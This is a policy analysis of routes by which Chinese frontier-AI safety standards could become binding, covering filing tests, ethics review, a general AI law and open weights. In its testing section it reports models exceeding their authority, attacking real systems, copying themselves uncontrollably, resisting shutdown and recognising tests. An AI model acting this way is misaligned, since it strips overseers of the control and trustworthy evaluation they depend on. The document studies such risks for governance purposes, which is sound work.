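A frontier-safety standard could become enforceable in four ways. The authorities could redraft it as a mandatory national standard, CAC could add it to the filing test for public AI services, a law or regulation could cite it, or ethics reviewers could use it to decide whether an AI project may go ahead. As of early December 2026, none of these steps is known to have been taken for a standard on loss of control or dangerous capabilities. CAC could probably act fastest, because it already runs a test and needs no new law. Ethics review covers more of companies' research, but companies mostly conduct it themselves.

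| Path | Who decides | Closest precedent | Position in early December 2026 | Covers models used only inside a company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | A ministry proposes it and SAC approves it | The labelling standard | A project on AI agents, but none known on frontier models | Unclear |
| Filing test | CAC, with TC260 as drafter | TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025 | No known plan to add frontier risks | No |
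| Citation in a law or regulation | The legislature, the State Council or ministries, depending on the rule's rank | Telecom equipment permits | A general AI law is in preparation | Yes, if the text says so |
| Ethics review | Company committees, and outside experts for projects on an official list | The 2023 rules on science ethics | In force since April 2026, without a frontier standard | Yes |

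### From industry standard to mandatory standard

To make one of its industry standards mandatory, MIIT would have to propose a national standard project to SAC and name a department that can already punish violations. SAC could also issue the text as a recommended national standard first.

No Chinese AI standard is known to have gone from industry standard to mandatory national standard. The closest AI example began as a practice guide, which ranks below an industry standard. TC260 published the guide, on labelling AI-generated content, in August 2023, and the mandatory labelling standard followed 18 months later. Outside AI, the authorities merged many industry standards into mandatory national ones after the 2015 reform, but those industry standards were already mandatory. The project on orthopaedic braces is a better precedent for making a voluntary text binding, though that text was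 already a national standard.

SESEC reports that MIIT/TC1 has also started developing its robot-testing standard as an international standard at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. An international standard would not bind Chinese developers either.

YD/T 7173-2026, the industry standard on AI risk management, would be hard to make mandatory as a whole because much of it covers how a company organises its work, which inspectors cannot easily verify. Drafters could more easily make a few of its requirements mandatory, such as an independent audit or a way to stop a system.

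An enforceable duty might not require a new standards project. The mandatory standard on AI agents is being drafted until late 2027, and CESI, which is subordinate to MIIT, is one of its drafters. A clause on agents that interfere with a stop command would fit the standard's subject. Adding one would be much quicker than starting a separate mandatory standard for frontier models, but it would cover only agents.

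### Adding frontier risks to the filing test

The Interim Measures on generative AI name no standard, so CAC could start using a new filing test without amending the Measures. TC260 published the first test document, TC260-003, about seven months after the Measures came out. It could presumably publish a short document on frontier risks as quickly if CAC wanted one.

Requiring expert tests for help with biological weapons from every provider would be expensive, because hundreds of companies have filed services. Most of their models are far less capable than frontier models, and testing a small customer-service model this way would achieve little. CAC could require the tests only for the most capable models, but it would then need a threshold for identifying them, which GB/T 45654-2025 does not have.

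The legal basis is also rather narrow. The security assessment applies to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, a criterion that doesn't cover a model's ability to break into computers. The lawyer Zeng Lin points out in the prosecutors' newspaper 检察日报 (*破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, 2026) that the Measures are only departmental rules.

Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, wants to move the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment into higher-level law when the time is right. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026), he lists this among the priorities for the next three to five years. A higher-level law could give the Cyberspace Administration of China clear authority to test for dangers other than harmful content.

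### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

China's legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025 and added an article on AI, Article 20, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under Article 20, the state supports AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight.

Zhi says the new clause provides a solid legal basis for trustworthy, reliable and controllable AI. Concordia AI reads it mainly as a policy signal, because it is in the chapter on what the state will support and promote, and creates no binding obligations for developers. Concordia AI's reading is more convincing on duties, because Article 20 directs the government to improve oversight but does not require developers to test anything.

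The clause could still help MIIT or CAC justify new rules. But a mandatory standard needs legal authority to punish violations, which the clause does not provide, so drafters would have to find that authority elsewhere in the law or in another rule.

### A general AI law

China has no general AI law. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer, according to AI Safety in China. Work seems to have picked up in 2026:

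- On 11 May, the State Council published a plan to speed up comprehensive legislation on the healthy development of AI. The legislature's own plan, published the same day, was more cautious. It asked the responsible bodies to research and draft such legislation, with a review "depending on the situation".
- On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning commission, also promised faster work on a comprehensive law. Wang said that the government would set up safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports.

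The promise about the life cycle matters for frontier safety because a life cycle normally begins with development, before any service is offered to the public. But Wang's statement does not say who will write these standards or whether they will be mandatory.

Chinese legal scholars disagree about how soon to pass a general AI law. Zhi favours starting with rules for particular sectors and passing a unified law once conditions are right, arguing that industries differ too much for one law to be precise and that legislators will learn what works from court cases and local experiments. 检察日报 describes an early consensus among scholars against writing one comprehensive law in a single step. An official in the legislature's research office also signalled a tailored approach in the spring, according to MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026).

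Zhou Hui, also of CASS, argues that China urgently needs a comprehensive law. In an essay that AI Safety in China summarised in late 2025, Zhou called the existing rules fragmented, poorly coordinated and weakly implemented, and rejected the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. Zhou acknowledged, however, that legal scholars had not agreed on the need for such a law.

The sector approach works well for products that already have their own law. In August 2026, legislators reviewed a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports. SAC approved the mandatory standard on automated driving systems in the same month. If the revision passes, both a law and a technical standard will cover autonomous vehicles. General-purpose models have no such sector law, so Zhou's argument is stronger for frontier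 risks than for most uses of AI.

Citing the standards in a State Council regulation could be quicker than citing them in a law. The State Council's 2026 agenda also includes revising the rules on internet information services, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The revised rules could refer to AI safety standards as the telecom regulations refer to equipment standards, although nothing published so far suggests they will. Ministries can also cite a standard in a joint rule, as CAC, MIIT and two other bodies did in the labelling measures.

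### What the scholars' drafts would require

Several groups of scholars have written model AI laws or proposals for an AI law. These texts have no legal force, but they show which duties legislators could easily adopt. Two of the groups directly addressed extreme risks in early 2026, according to AI Safety in China.

The CASS group outlined ten changes for the fourth version of its model law. One would require developers of foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) to monitor and assess risks, and to take technical measures against catastrophic crises caused by loss of control or cascading failures. Another would extend these duties to AI agents.

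Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law called for a legal framework with frontier safety standards, risk warnings, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. This proposal comes closest to the citation path, because such a law would need technical standards to specify what developers must do.

Zhou's essay goes further and proposes a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. A frontier-safety standard could set some of those conditions, for example by defining a test result that developers must report immediately, so that officials don't have to decide what counts as dangerous during a crisis.

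Zhejiang University published a draft with 99 articles on 24 September 2026. 红星新闻's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) explains its method, which grades a system in three ways:

- what it can do, in four levels from assisting people to acting autonomously
- how reliable and controllable its judgement is, also in four levels
- how much the task matters, in three levels

These grades can combine in 48 ways, and the draft requires the three to be compatible. A system that can act continuously but often fails to notice abnormal situations might be acceptable for sorting photographs, but not for adjusting a patient's medication. The assessment applies to a particular version, use and environment, and the developer has to repeat it when these change.

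Sun Xiaoxia, who presented the draft, told the outlet that AI risk comes from a mismatch between the three, not from the machine's power. This explanation works for a medical system with a known task, but less well for a model that could help someone design a pathogen, because the danger comes from the model's abilities and the user chooses the task. Sun also said the drafters still had to decide how to test a system's judgement and how large a gap counts as a mismatch.

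Version 2.0 followed on 7 November. 杨 (2026) reports in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* that it adds more detailed rules on agents, including what users authorise them to do, how they connect to other companies' platforms, and who is responsible for their mistakes. One question behind these rules is who pays when an agent orders the wrong takeaway. The rules are useful for commerce but have little to do with an agent that resists its operator.

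### Compulsory ethics review

The ethics review measures that MIIT and nine other bodies issued in April 2026 are already in force. They cover research and development in China that may raise ethical risks in areas such as human dignity, public order, or life and health, so they apply before a product exists, unlike the filing. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation.

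Suppose a developer wants to train a model that will run experiments inside the company and never serve the public. The review would go roughly like this:

1. The project leader applies to the company's ethics committee with the planned algorithms, data sources and testing methods, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. A company without a suitable committee has to use an outside service centre.
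2. Under the general procedure, at least five committee members meet. They consider six subjects, including whether users can control the system and intervene in its operation.
3. The committee generally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it.
4. The committee reviews an approved project again, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or end it if the risks change.

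Certain projects also need a compulsory review by outside experts, whom local authorities or government departments organise. The experts have 30 days to check whether the first decision was sound, and follow-up reviews then take place at least every six months. The current list covers three types of project:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
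- models and apps that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health

The developer's internal research model might not fall under any of these types, because it has no public audience and isn't used in an obviously dangerous setting. A large public chatbot would probably fall under the second type, but Article 26 may exempt it from the expert review, since it allows an exemption when a filing or approval procedure already includes ethical requirements. If officials treat CAC's filing as such a procedure, many of the most capable public models could be subject to a content test instead of the expert review.

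MIIT and the science ministry can change the list together with other departments. They could add the training of models above a certain level of capability without a new law, but they have not announced such a category. The list has a precedent in the 2023 general rules on science ethics, which required expert review for high-risk activities, including highly autonomous decision systems.

Standards have only a supporting role in the measures so far. Article 4 promotes national, industry and other standards on AI ethics but does not oblige committees to use any of them. MIIT, which is responsible for interpreting the measures, could change this through guidance. If the guidance required committees to check every large training project against an industry standard, that standard would become binding in practice.

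The review has serious weaknesses as a safety check. Members of an internal committee may find it hard to stop their employer's most important project, even though the measures require the company to let them work independently. The outside experts review the committee's opinion, but the measures don't require them to test the model. Article 32 leaves penalties to the Cybersecurity Law and other laws, so it is unclear what penalty a developer would face for approving a dangerous project after a superficial review.

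Geopolitechs also writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. The translated articles contain no such requirement. If CAC did require this proof, a developer could not launch a model without an ethics review during development.

### Are the tests good enough?

All four paths need something an official can check, and tests for loss of control are still immature. In *AI越界警示*, an October 2026 article, Hu Naying, deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, writes that China still needs better ways to evaluate models during development, assess dangerous autonomous abilities and monitor systems after deployment. An agent's improper actions can be hidden among many normal ones, and a single test soon goes out of date when the developer adds tools or permissions.

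Researchers can already produce worrying behaviour in experiments. CAICT repeated tests in which some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under particular conditions. In a Shanghai AI Laboratory study summarised by Concordia AI, researchers placed 21 models in situations such as a sudden rise in workload or a cut in computing resources, and more than half showed a tendency to copy themselves without control.

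Such results depend heavily on the situation, which is a good reason not to base a legal pass mark on one experiment. A model may copy itself to handle extra work because it takes its instructions too far, or refrain from copying itself because it has detected the test.

Tests for misuse are more developed than tests for hidden goals. According to AI Safety in China's summary of CAICT's 2025 tests of coding models, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. A standard could therefore set requirements on help with cyberattacks before researchers agree on how to measure hidden goals.

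A standard can also require precautions that work even if nobody understands the model's intentions. Hu points out that telling a model not to use the internet is no substitute for isolating its network. An inspector can check whether a test environment is isolated, whether an agent has only the permissions it needs, and whether someone outside the system can cut off the agent's access. These measures would limit the damage an untrustworthy model could do.

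*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends a similar approach for harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse. It says developers should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the option to shut a system down. The report comes from a programme of the World Internet Conference, which CAC organises. It also says that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks are not well enough understood, so the thresholds would have to change as evidence accumulates.

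### Internal models and open weights

Even a good test has no effect on models that the rules do not cover. In a 2025 article in the journal *Science*, legal scholars and employees of companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek wrote that Chinese rules focus on providers of AI services and exempt research and the open release of models. They considered this good for innovation but, according to Concordia AI, also suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because people could misuse open ones in extremely dangerous ways.

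For internal models, the gap includes the period when a developer knows least about what it has built. A model with access to the company's code and computers could cause harm months before anyone applies for a filing. Ethics review applies during this period, and a new law could too. Hu wants risk management to cover research and testing, with clear responsibility for high-risk training and experiments.

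A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. CAC can test a public chatbot that someone later builds on the model, but not the copies that people run privately, so a useful standard would have to apply before the developer releases the weights.

There are reasons not to restrict open models too broadly. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers argue cybersecurity teams can inspect, modify and use these models for defence. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University see no urgent need to regulate open models yet, but warn that this could change quickly if capabilities jump. They propose a permanent centre to assess open models and assign them one of three risk levels, based on how capable they are and how widely they could spread. Only highly capable models that could do serious damage if misused would reach the top level.

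A mandatory standard might cover open weights more easily than the filing requirement does, because publishing a model for download could count as "providing" a product under the Standardization Law. But the authorities have not settled whether weights are a product under that law.

### Rivalry between committees

The committees that draft AI standards answer to different authorities. According to SESEC, MIIT's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, has urged MIIT/TC1 to quickly become a leading standards organisation with significant international influence. This ambition could make the committee reluctant to hand over its best work.

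The body that drafts a standard may need another body to enforce it. CAC has little reason to put an MIIT standard into its filing test if TC260 can write one under CAC's guidance. MIIT could instead use its own standard in ethics review. A developer might then have to run two sets of tests for the same risk, with different definitions and pass marks.

The rivalry has limits, though. Wei Kai of CAICT holds posts in both MIIT/TC1 and TC260's AI safety group, and Wei and Hu also contributed to the World Internet Conference report. Ten bodies agreed on the ethics review measures. Competition may help early on, since two committees can try different tests and later keep the better one. It becomes harmful when officials have to choose a single test and neither side gives way.

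### How urgent is loss of control?

Officials also have to decide that the problem deserves their time. In a November 2025 report, CAICT ranked governance priorities by the severity and likelihood of each harm and the maturity of the technology behind it. It gave loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks) a medium-to-low priority. CAICT considered the potential harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It gave leaks from chatbots in some industries a medium priority because they were less severe but already likely.

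The report came from people close to the standards system, though it is not government policy. Its four authors had ties to CAICT, the AI industry alliance, MIIT and the police ministry, according to ChinAI. CAICT's first benchmark, in April 2024, included questions on a model's tendency to seek power, but its published tests had moved away from such questions by the time of the report.

Warnings from senior officials became stronger in 2026. In June, Premier Li Qiang told an international audience in Dalian that "we cannot ignore increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Artificial intelligence hopes meet global risks at Summer Davos*. Xinhua's *(Summer Davos) China to continue to participate in global governance on AI* (2026) also reported that he warned of severe consequences if governance fell behind. In September, the minister of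 state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The same month, TC260 issued its Framework 3.0 under CAC's guidance. The framework includes examples of models that resisted shutdown.

The speeches are weaker evidence than the framework because neither assigned anyone to write a standard. Hu's article may matter more to MIIT because it comes from the same institute as the 2025 ranking. She writes that recent incidents do not prove that AI is generally out of control, but that China should act before the risks spread. If models already exceed their authority in CAICT's own tests, the judgement that this is unlikely in the near term needs revising, and such behaviour would then have a higher priority under CAICT's method.

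The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report still names crime and other misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and treats catastrophic risks as a subject for forward-looking assessment. That order is reasonable for dealing with today's incidents but poor for scheduling standards, because a mandatory standard takes two years or more to write and bring into force. If drafters wait until loss of control seems likely, they will probably finish too late.

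### The case for voluntary standards first

There are good arguments for keeping frontier-safety standards voluntary at first. MIIT can issue an industry standard without the longer procedure required for a mandatory one, and can replace a test once models can recognise it. If a mandatory test stopped working, developers could still cite a pass as proof of safety, and in that respect the test would be worse than none.

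A voluntary period also lets drafters find out what works. Suppose a standard requires an agent to stop within ten seconds. Trials might show that stopping a database update halfway corrupts the records, and that the agent should instead finish the current operation and start no new ones. Discovering this with five volunteers causes less disruption than discovering it with every developer in the country. The results would also help SAC judge whether inspectors can verify the requirement.

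Experts interviewed by 检察日报 describe the underlying problem as the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easy to control early, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but hard to control once the harm is clear. A voluntary standard is a compromise that lets companies start building the necessary skills and records while officials are still learning.

The compromise works best for limited, reversible harms and is much less suitable for a model that could help cause a disaster the first time someone misuses it. The developers most likely to volunteer already take safety seriously, so a trial could make the standard look easier to meet than it is. Some basic precautions, such as isolating dangerous tests from real networks and reporting serious incidents, do not need a long trial. The authorities could make these mandatory first and leave the tests for deception voluntary until those tests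 are more reliable.

For frontier safety, MIIT would also need evidence from trials with the developers themselves, not only from the planned pilots in finance and health care. Hu calls for a cycle of testing, feedback, correction and retesting so that safety requirements are put into practice. A published date for reviewing the results would make it harder for MIIT to keep a successful test voluntary indefinitely.
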